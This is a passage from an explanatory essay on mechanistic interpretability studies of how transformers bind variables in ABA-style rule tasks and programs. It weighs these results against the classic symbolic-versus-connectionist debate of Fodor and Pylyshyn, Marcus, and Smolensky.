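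These results suggest that the near-zero flip rate in Li and Webb's runs with few training prompts may partly reflect an inability to output unseen tokens, rather than the absence of a role signal. The vocabulary in these runs had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts of four tokens each can include at most 800 of them, so over 90% of the tokens were unseen. The model can't flip to an unseen token if it can't output that token.

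### A rotation in place of retrieval

Li and Webb's transformers infer the rule with symbol abstraction heads, as Llama does, but they apply it by a rotation instead of with symbolic induction and retrieval heads:

1. At the third token, symbol abstraction heads record whether the token repeats the first item or the second.
2. The final position collects both tokens of the query example and stores them in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B. A subspace is a set of directions in the residual stream that can hold information without disturbing the rest.
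3. The final position also receives information about the rule from the finished example.
4. Over the next layers, the contents of the residual stream rotate by an amount that depends on the rule. Under ABA, the rotation brings the A token into the subspace from which the model reads its answer. Under ABB, it brings the B token there.

Simplified to one slot per subspace, the final position of the example prompts changes like this:

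```
early layers:              A slot = ks      B slot = ixe
late layers, under ABA:    answer slot = ks
late layers, under ABB:    answer slot = ixe
```

To test this account, Li and Webb trained classifiers on the final position of a model with 2,000 tokens. The query always used the same two tokens, in either order. We can again call them "ks" and "ixe". On ABA prompts, a classifier learned to tell whether "ks" was the correct answer. Under ABA, "ks" is correct exactly when it has role A, so the classifier could have learned to detect its role or its correctness. Li and Webb then tried the classifier on ABB prompts, where "ks" is correct when it has role B. They did the same in the opposite direction and averaged the results:

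| Layers, counted from 0 | Classifier agrees with the role of "ks" | Classifier agrees with whether "ks" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

The early layers therefore represent which token has which role, and the late layers represent which token is the answer. The change happens mostly in layers 5 and 6, but no one has tested with an intervention whether it causes the answer.

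In Llama, the final position first represents "the next item is A" and then uses attention to fetch "ks". In the small model, both candidates are already represented at the final position, so the model only has to select one. The small model's prompts make this easy because they end with the last query item, "ixe", and the model needs to bring in only "ks" from the previous position. The Llama prompts end with "^", which contains neither item.

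Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, though they have not tested this. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) found that a model's mechanisms depend on its training task. They trained transformers on arithmetic in which the meaning of each token changed from one sequence to the next. The models developed a head that copies answers from equivalent facts, as well as ways to recognise the identity element (which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition) and to rule out impossible answers. These mechanisms would be of little use for ABA.

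### A symbol or a switch

A flip rate of 100% shows that the model has an internal signal for the rule and that the later layers use it. It also shows that the same vector works for many different filler tokens, which is one requirement for a variable.

But a simple program would produce the same result if it set a flag when the last two items of an example are identical, then output the second query item if the flag is on and the first if it is off. Changing the flag would flip every answer, even though the flag has no filler and the program never represents A or B. For the standard transformer, Li and Webb have other evidence of role representations, including attention patterns and comparisons of activations. For the MLP and the altered transformers, the evidence is mainly the flip rate.

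Their models with ten rules could help to separate these possibilities. ABABA and ABABB differ only in the role of the last item, as do AABAA and AABAB. One could estimate a vector for the difference between A and B from the first pair of rules and use it to swap the role in the second. If the vector represents the role, the swap should work. If it only switches between ABABA and ABABB, it should have little effect on the second pair. If it marks immediate repetition, it would push in the wrong direction, because the rule that ends in a repetition is ABABB in the first pair and AABAA in the second.

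### Training on many rules

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, an earlier study by Ali Al-Saeedi and Aki Härmä, trained small transformers on far more rules. Each rule was a pattern of eight items built from three variables. AABBCCAC, for example, can become "33117737" or "66227767". Each sequence contained four examples of one pattern, and the model had to predict the last digit of the fourth. The researchers kept a fifth of the 1,806 patterns for testing, so their models had to infer unfamiliar rules from the prompt. Li and Webb instead tested rules that their models had been trained on.

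All five runs of a three-layer model reached at least 98% accuracy. Of five runs of a two-layer model, two reached 100%, two reached between 96% and 98%, and one never got past about 60%. Models with one layer failed. In two of the three-layer runs, accuracy rose suddenly, after about 15,000 steps in one and 70,000 in the other, so chance differences between runs can greatly affect when the ability appears.

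In successful models, Al-Saeedi and Härmä found what they call an abstraction head. When the model processes the first 6 of "66227767", this head attends to the second 3 of "33117737", which is in the same position as the digit the model has to predict next. Because the head looks up the corresponding position in an earlier example, it is more like a symbolic induction head than a symbol abstraction head, which matches tokens within one example.

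This fits Li and Webb's suggestion, because a head of this kind appeared when the training data included many rules and several examples per prompt. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. The evidence for the head is limited to attention patterns. Copying the 3 would give the wrong answer, since the next digit is 6, and the study does not show whether the head instead carries "same as the previous item". All examples have the same length, so the head could find the right place by looking a fixed distance back. In a second version of the task, which listed the three digits of each example at the start, some models succeeded without any such head.

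### Learning to follow variables in programs

The ABA task binds each variable directly to a token. In a computer program, a variable can also refer to another variable:

```
m = 4
t = m
d = 7
c = t
#c:
```

The correct answer to the last line is the value of *c*, which is 4. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs of this kind, each with 16 assignments and a final question. Finding the answer took one to four steps, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions.

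The model learned in three phases. In the first 800 steps it learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. From step 1,200 its accuracy jumped to 56%, because it had learned to give the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often worked because longer chains usually start near the top of a program. Between about step 34,000 and the end of training at step 105,400, accuracy rose above 99%. Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases.

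To find out how the final model works, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program with a different number at the start of the chain and patched activations from that run into the run on the original program. In the example, patching would show the 4 first at "t = m", then at "c = t", and finally at the question. The model passes the number along the chain through successive layers, mostly layers 6 to 9 for chains of up to four steps. One attention head handles two of the steps, so the model reuses at least part of the mechanism across steps.

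The model also did well on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top of the program. It is unclear how, since a model with 12 layers could follow only 12 steps at one step per layer. If these programs also had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain left at most three lines for distractions, and a model could often find the right number without following the whole chain.

In a simpler model, the parts of such a mechanism develop at different times. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with sums that wrap around at 59 as hours do at 12. The model first learned to add plain numbers, then to look up variables, and only later to handle the hardest new combinations. Its last MLP adds numbers the same way whether they appear directly or through variables. Certain variables never came first in a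 sum during training, but the model was right 99.6% of the time when they appeared in positions new to them. This test is a milder version of Li and Webb's reversed roles, because other variables had appeared in both positions during training.

Wu and colleagues' model kept the early shortcut after training. When the answer is on the first line, the finished model still mostly sends that number straight to the end, and the general mechanism takes over when this would give the wrong answer. The original test could not reveal the shortcut because accuracy exceeded 99.9%, but changing the length of the program did. In programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply for answers on the first line but stayed high for answers further down.

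## Whether this counts as symbol processing

Yang and colleagues describe the three stages as a symbolic architecture that emerged through training. Whether "symbolic" is the right word depends on what a system must do to process symbols. Philosophers and psychologists had argued about that for decades before researchers studied the internals of language models. Most wanted to know whether the human mind processes symbols, as a computer program does, and whether a neural network could do the same.

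### Representations with parts

The best-known criteria come from a 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared these networks, which they called Connectionist, with what they called Classical systems. A Classical system meets two conditions:

1. Its representations have parts. Simple representations combine into complex ones, and the meaning of a complex one depends on its parts and their arrangement.
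2. Its processes respond to this structure. An operation can apply to every representation of a certain form, whatever the parts happen to be.

They illustrate this with a machine that writes P on a tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The same operation derives "A" from "A&B" and "(AvBvC)" from "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)". The "A" it writes was already part of the "A&B" on the tape. In the Connectionist version, a node that stands for "A&B" has a connection that lets it excite another node that stands for "A". The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node has no such part. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

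Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must be Classical because thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts. If each thought were a separate node, a mind could be capable of one without the other. They also argued from productivity, the ability of a finite mind to form an unlimited number of thoughts, but they relied on it less because Connectionists could deny that human abilities are unlimited.

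They had no objection to a network that implements a Classical system, as electronic circuits implement a program. But such a network would be a theory of the mind's hardware and would not challenge the Classical theory of thinking. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which a network either fails to explain systematicity, and so is an inadequate theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is no alternative to the Classical theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not be disagreeing about structure.

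### The circuit against the criteria

The rules in the ABA task look much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's operation on P&Q:

```
Classical machine:   P & Q      →  P
ABA:                 x ^ y ^    →  x
ABB:                 x ^ y ^    →  y
```

The circuit meets the second condition reasonably well. Retrieval heads find an item by its role and copy whatever token fills that role, and the circuit uses mostly the same heads for both rules.

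The first condition depends on how a role and its filler combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised a proposal to represent "John loves the girl" with single-unit features such as "John-agent". "John-agent" would then have no more in common with "John-patient" than with any other feature, so the proposal would not explain why people who can think of John as loving can also think of him as loved. The equivalent in the ABA task would be an indivisible vector for "iac as A". The decoder that told A from B on unfamiliar tokens counts against this, because it could only work if the heads' outputs have something in common whenever the role is the same.

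The models are also systematic in a limited sense, since they can complete both lines that begin "ks ^ ixe" and lines that begin "ixe ^ ks". But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more than this, because they thought the mind's architecture guarantees that it is systematic. A transformer's architecture allows systematic behaviour, but whether a model learns it depends on the training data. When Li and Webb reserved each token for one role during training, their networks learned a shortcut and failed once the roles were reversed.

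Gary Marcus, who ran the infant experiments, made operations over variables central to his account in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). "The third item is the same as the first" is such an operation because it holds for any item. The circuit applies it to arbitrary tokens from the model's vocabulary, but it may not work for every one, since a transformer may be unable to output a token that never appeared in its training data. A variable in a computer program is also limited, to values that the computer's memory can encode, but it accepts all of them from the start, while a network may first need experience with each token.

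Yang and colleagues' criteria for symbol processing are indirection and invariance across fillers, and their evidence largely supports both. These are weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's criteria because they don't require variables to combine into larger structures. A program with two variables, one lookup instruction and no way to build complex expressions would satisfy them.

### Fillers with structure of their own

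Every filler in the ABA task is a single token, so the task can't show whether the circuit could handle a complex one, such as the "(AvBvC)" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. A prompt that tests this might look like this:

```
(iac ilege) ^ yi ^ (iac ilege)
(ptest ks) ^ ixe ^ ?
```

The answer is "(ptest ks)", so the model would have to treat two tokens as one item and copy both in the right order. If items also varied in length, the third item would no longer be a fixed number of tokens from the start of the line. Heads that find items by position would then have to count separators or brackets instead of tokens.

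A harder version would nest patterns inside other patterns. The A in an outer ABA line could itself be an ABA line, whose own A could be another. This is recursion, one way a finite system can produce an unlimited number of structures. English has it, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. The proposed circuit runs each stage once, in a fixed order of layers. It is unclear how the circuit would handle several levels of nesting, since a token could be A in the inner pattern and part of B in the outer one.

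Unlimited depth would be an unfair standard for any real system. People struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of recursive ability. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a similar allowance may apply to some failures of neural networks. But two or three levels would be a fair test, and ABA prompts have only one. The programs that Wu and colleagues used come closer because a variable could refer to another variable, but the final value was still a single number rather than a structure.

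### Several items in one vector

Nested patterns also create a problem for binding. Binding by addition, as Yang and colleagues assume, works in the ABA task because each token has a position of its own. If the model had to store the whole line in one vector, addition would lose track of which token has which role:

```
(ks + A) + (ixe + B)  =  (ks + B) + (ixe + A)
```

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make the same point with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which would have the same representation if a network simply added up the words. They propose that networks instead learn something close to a tensor product representation, which one of them, Paul Smolensky, introduced in 1990. It multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. It then adds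 the grids for all the pairs:

```
representation = W( sum over pairs of ( filler ⊗ role ) ) + b
```

The symbol ⊗ stands for this multiplication, and *W* and *b* reshape the grid into an ordinary vector. As an invented example, let "ks" be (2, 1), "ixe" be (0, 3), A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1). The two ways of assigning the roles now give different grids:

```
ks as A, ixe as B:      2  0          ks as B, ixe as A:      0  2
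                        1  3                                  3  1
```

In each grid, the first column holds the token with role A and the second holds the token with role B. Li and Webb found that the final position in their small transformers similarly kept the two tokens of the query example in separate subspaces, one for each role. Those networks may therefore have learned a simple tensor product representation.

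To test the idea more widely, McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER:

1. Choose a set of fillers and roles for the network's inputs.
2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the equation's output comes as close as possible to the network's own representation of each input.
3. Put the equation's output in place of the network's representation and check whether the network still behaves in the same way.

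They applied it to small networks trained to manipulate lists and to seven large language models, and studied one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The replacement had little or no effect on the networks' behaviour. When they changed only the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", from subject adjective to object adjective, the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The fitted equation also worked for new pairings of words and roles. After being fitted on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still predicted the representation of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

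This is better evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition than anything from the ABA task, because the representations have several parts and the equation uses the same vectors to build new combinations. It is weaker evidence for the second condition, because the method doesn't identify the operations that use the structure. The equation replaces the representation, but the network's own later layers still process the replacement.

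GPT-2 XL, one of the seven models, did badly on ABA and ABB, but McCoy and colleagues still found structured representations in it. A model can apparently learn to represent fillers and roles without being able to infer unfamiliar roles from examples. Subjects and objects occur throughout ordinary text, so a model has many chances to learn those roles in training, but in the ABA task it has to work out from two lines which roles matter.

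### A transformer built to process symbols

Training can only produce a mechanism that the architecture can implement. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, showed what a transformer can implement by designing one and choosing all of its weights.

Their network solves a task they call templatic generation. The prompt contains one example of a question and its answer, followed by a new question. For instance, the example may turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should then produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The template behind both is:

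```
x was V by y   →   V (y, x)
```

As in the ABA task, the words can be gibberish. Smolensky and colleagues wanted a network that would copy the pattern even if the prompt misused a familiar word, for example by pairing "thrice x" with "x x". The task is also harder than ABA because a filler can be several words long, and the answer can rearrange the fillers and contain fixed symbols such as brackets. ABA would be a very small template in this scheme, with two one-word fillers and an answer that repeats the first.

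They wrote the solution in a programming language of their own, the Production System Language (PSL). A production is a rule with a condition and an action. In PSL, a condition can only require that certain variables have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables. A production for the last step of the ABA task might look roughly like this (the example is invented and isn't in PSL's actual notation):

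```
IF    the variable needed here is A
AND   an earlier position is in the same line and has the variable A
THEN  copy the token at that position to here
```

Two stages of translation turn such a program into a transformer:

1. A compiler translates the productions into instructions for what Smolensky and colleagues call the QKV Machine. This is a symbolic version of a transformer, in which positions exchange information through queries, keys and values that consist of symbols instead of numbers. In the example, the query would be "last line, variable A", the key at "ks" would match it, and the value would be "ks".
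2. A second step encodes these symbols as vectors and works out the weight matrices that produce the right queries, keys and values. The result is a numerical network made only of attention layers.

The invented production does what Yang and colleagues say retrieval heads do. The condition "in the same line" is explicit in the production, but its counterpart in Llama-3.1 70B is still unknown.

Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL is Turing universal, which means it can express any computation a computer could carry out with unlimited time and memory. Nothing about attention therefore prevents a network from processing symbols. They still want to extend their framework to cover composition and recursion, among other things. PSL can already express both in principle because it is universal, but their template task doesn't require nested structures.

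The proof concerns what a network can compute when someone chooses its weights. Training might never produce those weights, and Smolensky and colleagues state in the journal version that their work addresses computability, not learnability. For example, copying a symbol is easy to program, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to learn to copy symbols they have never seen. The constructed network also differs from Llama because it uses discrete attention, which selects only the matching positions, whereas softmax gives every position some weight.

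The construction provides precise hypotheses about trained models. Smolensky and colleagues say that symbolic theory would be vindicated if trained language models turn out to use mechanisms like those in the construction. The Llama results are evidence for a few of the parts, such as matching on a variable and copying a token, but not for a complete program.

### Whether the machinery must be innate

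Yang and colleagues think their results count against both sides of the old debate. They reject both the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns from their training text and the claim that neural networks need built-in symbol-processing machinery. But they agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that some form of symbol processing is necessary, and suggest that networks must develop it themselves to acquire abstract reasoning.

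The evidence doesn't justify the word "only." Across the 13 models, success on ABA and ABB is only correlated with having all three types of head. Li and Webb's network with a small vocabulary became accurate on new prompts before it developed a role signal. A network can therefore do well on a small version of the task without symbolic mechanisms, though they may be the only practical solution when the vocabulary is large.

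Yang and colleagues name Marcus among those who claim that the machinery must be innate. But in a 2022 essay for Noema, Marcus wrote that his book had left the question open, although he thought it unlikely that symbol manipulation could be learned. He also distinguished how a system acquires a mechanism from how the system works once it has it. In his view, "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because a network that learns to manipulate symbols still manipulates symbols.

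Marcus also sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can acquire it with suitable training, and those that can't acquire it fully. At the time, he put deep learning in the last group because networks failed to learn operations such as multiplication reliably. If Yang and colleagues are right, Llama-3.1 70B has acquired at least one symbolic operation. This would support his view of how a reasoning system must work but count against his estimate of what networks could learn. Part of his case for innateness came from the infant experiments, which large studies have since failed to reproduce.

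Marcus was replying to *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, in which Browning and LeCun argued that people and machines can learn symbol manipulation from experience. They suggested that symbolic reasoning comes in degrees, and that people first invented symbols to communicate and only later used them in their heads. They attribute to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the view that a network needs to use symbols correctly in the world but doesn't need to manipulate them internally. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such outward use even in GPT-3, which could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning, although neither its architecture nor its training explicitly favored internal symbols. On Hinton's view, the ABA circuit is an interesting detail of how one model works, but a model without it would be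 no less capable if it gave the same answers.

Yang and colleagues point out that attention in transformers has comparison and a form of indirection built in. Each token also has its own position, which keeps bindings separate. These features make symbol processing easier to learn but may not be essential, since Li and Webb found a signal for the rule even in a network without attention.

### What networks can show about minds

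Taylor Webb co-wrote both the ABA study and the article by Griffiths and colleagues, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The article argues that modern neural networks weaken the case for symbols in the human mind.

The argument concerns three abilities that psychologists have taken as signs of symbol processing:

- **Compositionality**, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training.
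- **Productivity**, the ability to produce new structures. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated in one study had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
- **Strong inductive biases**, the assumptions that let people learn from little data. Language models need trillions of words of training, compared with an estimated 10 to 100 million for people, but once trained they can learn new tasks from a few examples.

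Since neural networks now show these abilities to a considerable degree, Griffiths and colleagues argue that the abilities are no longer good evidence that people think in symbols.

They still give symbols a role by separating two levels of explanation taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses to solve it. Networks learn these abilities by training on data from language, mathematics and computer code, which are symbolic systems, so a symbolic theory can describe the problem correctly even if neither people nor networks solve it by manipulating symbols. For ABA, "repeat the first item" correctly describes the problem whatever happens inside the model. Yang and colleagues claim that the model represents the variable A and uses it to find the answer, which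 is a claim about the algorithmic level.

The two papers are in tension, because networks are a counterexample to the old argument only if they produce these abilities without symbols. If they succeed because they have developed symbolic mechanisms, the abilities were good evidence of symbols after all, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that transformers are one more implementation of a Classical system.

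Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, or might differ from them so much that psychology should give up symbols, and they think the truth is probably somewhere in between. They mainly claim that behaviour alone can't show which view is right, and they call for research on the mechanisms inside networks, which is what Yang and colleagues do. The two papers are therefore compatible as long as the ABA result remains a single case. If researchers found similar mechanisms behind most of the abilities on the list, it would be hard to keep calling the networks "subsymbolic", as Griffiths and colleagues do.

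GPT-2 is a reason to expect a mixed outcome. It produces new sentence structures, a supposed sign of symbol processing, even though it has almost no symbol abstraction heads. Something other than the full ABA circuit must produce them, although that mechanism may be symbolic in another way, as the results of McCoy and colleagues suggest.

Even finding that a network is thoroughly symbolic wouldn't show that people work the same way. Griffiths and colleagues ask how far similar behaviour requires similar mechanisms, and no experiment on language models can answer that for the brain.

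### How much a simple task can show

Yang and colleagues concede that the ABA task is simple compared with the tasks in recent debates about reasoning. They defend it as a clear case of abstraction, which makes it useful for studying the mechanism. One well-understood case is enough to refute the claim that networks can't use variables at all, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

The letter-string and word problems only partly extend the result, because they involve similar stages but often different heads. McCoy and colleagues' results cover many more kinds of input, but they concern how networks represent structure, not the three stages. The Classical theory's most distinctive claims are about nested structure, and no one has yet traced variables through all three stages in a task that has it.

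### Approximate symbols

The heads' outputs keep traces of the token, so Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models implement symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them.

Physical computers are approximate at a lower level too. A circuit may represent the digit 1 by 4.8 volts at one moment and 5.1 at another. We still call the digit exact because the next component treats both voltages alike. The same standard could apply to a language model. Traces of the token would matter only if they affected later layers enough to change the answer.

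Small errors also matter more in longer computations. Llama-3.1 70B is 95% accurate on two-example prompts. If a problem required ten steps, each with that accuracy, and errors were independent, the model would get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A Classical machine that applies its rule to P&Q doesn't accumulate errors this way, apart from hardware faults.

Human reasoning is hardly exact either. People share content effects with language models, and Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained to behave symbolically can predict people's varied responses better than purely symbolic models. If symbols have to be exact, much of human reasoning may not count as symbol processing. Inexactness also affects the charge of "mere implementation". Psychologists could ignore a network that followed its symbolic description perfectly, but they need the network to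 explain any regular departures from that description.

### The dispute over analogies

Robustness has been a major issue in a separate dispute about analogies. In 2023, Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded in 2024 by testing people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on letter strings based on a rearranged alphabet. People still did well, but the models became less accurate. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than it had seemed. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that GPT-4 could solve such problems if it was allowed to write and run code. They argued that the models had trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, and that this shouldn't be mistaken for a failure to see the analogy.

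The reply shows that GPT-4 could work out the rule well enough to write a program for it, but not that the model could apply the rule internally, since the program did that. Opiełka and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1 70B, a model from 2024, also failed almost completely on rearranged alphabets. By contrast, Griffiths and colleagues cite the high score of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each demonstrate a new rule. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 are now far behind the best models, so their failures aren't evidence of a permanent limit.

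The dispute also bears only indirectly on variables, because solving a letter-string problem requires a model to know which letter comes next as well as keep track of roles. Rearranging the alphabet makes the next letter harder to identify, so a model could handle roles perfectly and still fail. ABA doesn't require knowing the order of tokens in an alphabet, because a head only has to detect that two tokens are the same. This may be why a model can be reliable on ABA but unreliable on letter strings.

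### Whether the symbols belong to the model or the analyst

A researcher can label any activation "A", just as Fodor and Pylyshyn's Connectionist could label a node "A&B". The label isn't evidence of symbol processing, because the network runs the same way without it. In a Classical machine, by contrast, the structure of the symbols causes the behaviour, so changing the symbols changes what the machine does.

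The patching results partly answer this objection by showing that the representation has a causal role, which a mere label would not have. They do not establish whether the representation is a variable, a switch between two rules or a marker for immediate repetition.

Griffiths and colleagues say that researchers need a better theory of when one kind of system implements another. A useful requirement would be that the symbolic description predicts new cases better than rival descriptions do. For example, describing a model as switching between ABA and ABB gives no prediction about a third rule, whereas describing it as using a variable A predicts that A will keep its meaning in any rule that contains it.

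Researchers could use the method of McCoy and colleagues to apply this requirement to ABA. They could fit the equation to prompts in which "ks" only has the role A, then use it to predict the model's activity when "ks" has the role B. They could also hold out a whole rule, fitting the role vectors on ABA and ABB and testing them on AABA. If the predicted activity could replace the real activity without changing the model's answers, a description in terms of roles and fillers would explain something that a switch or a repetition marker could not.
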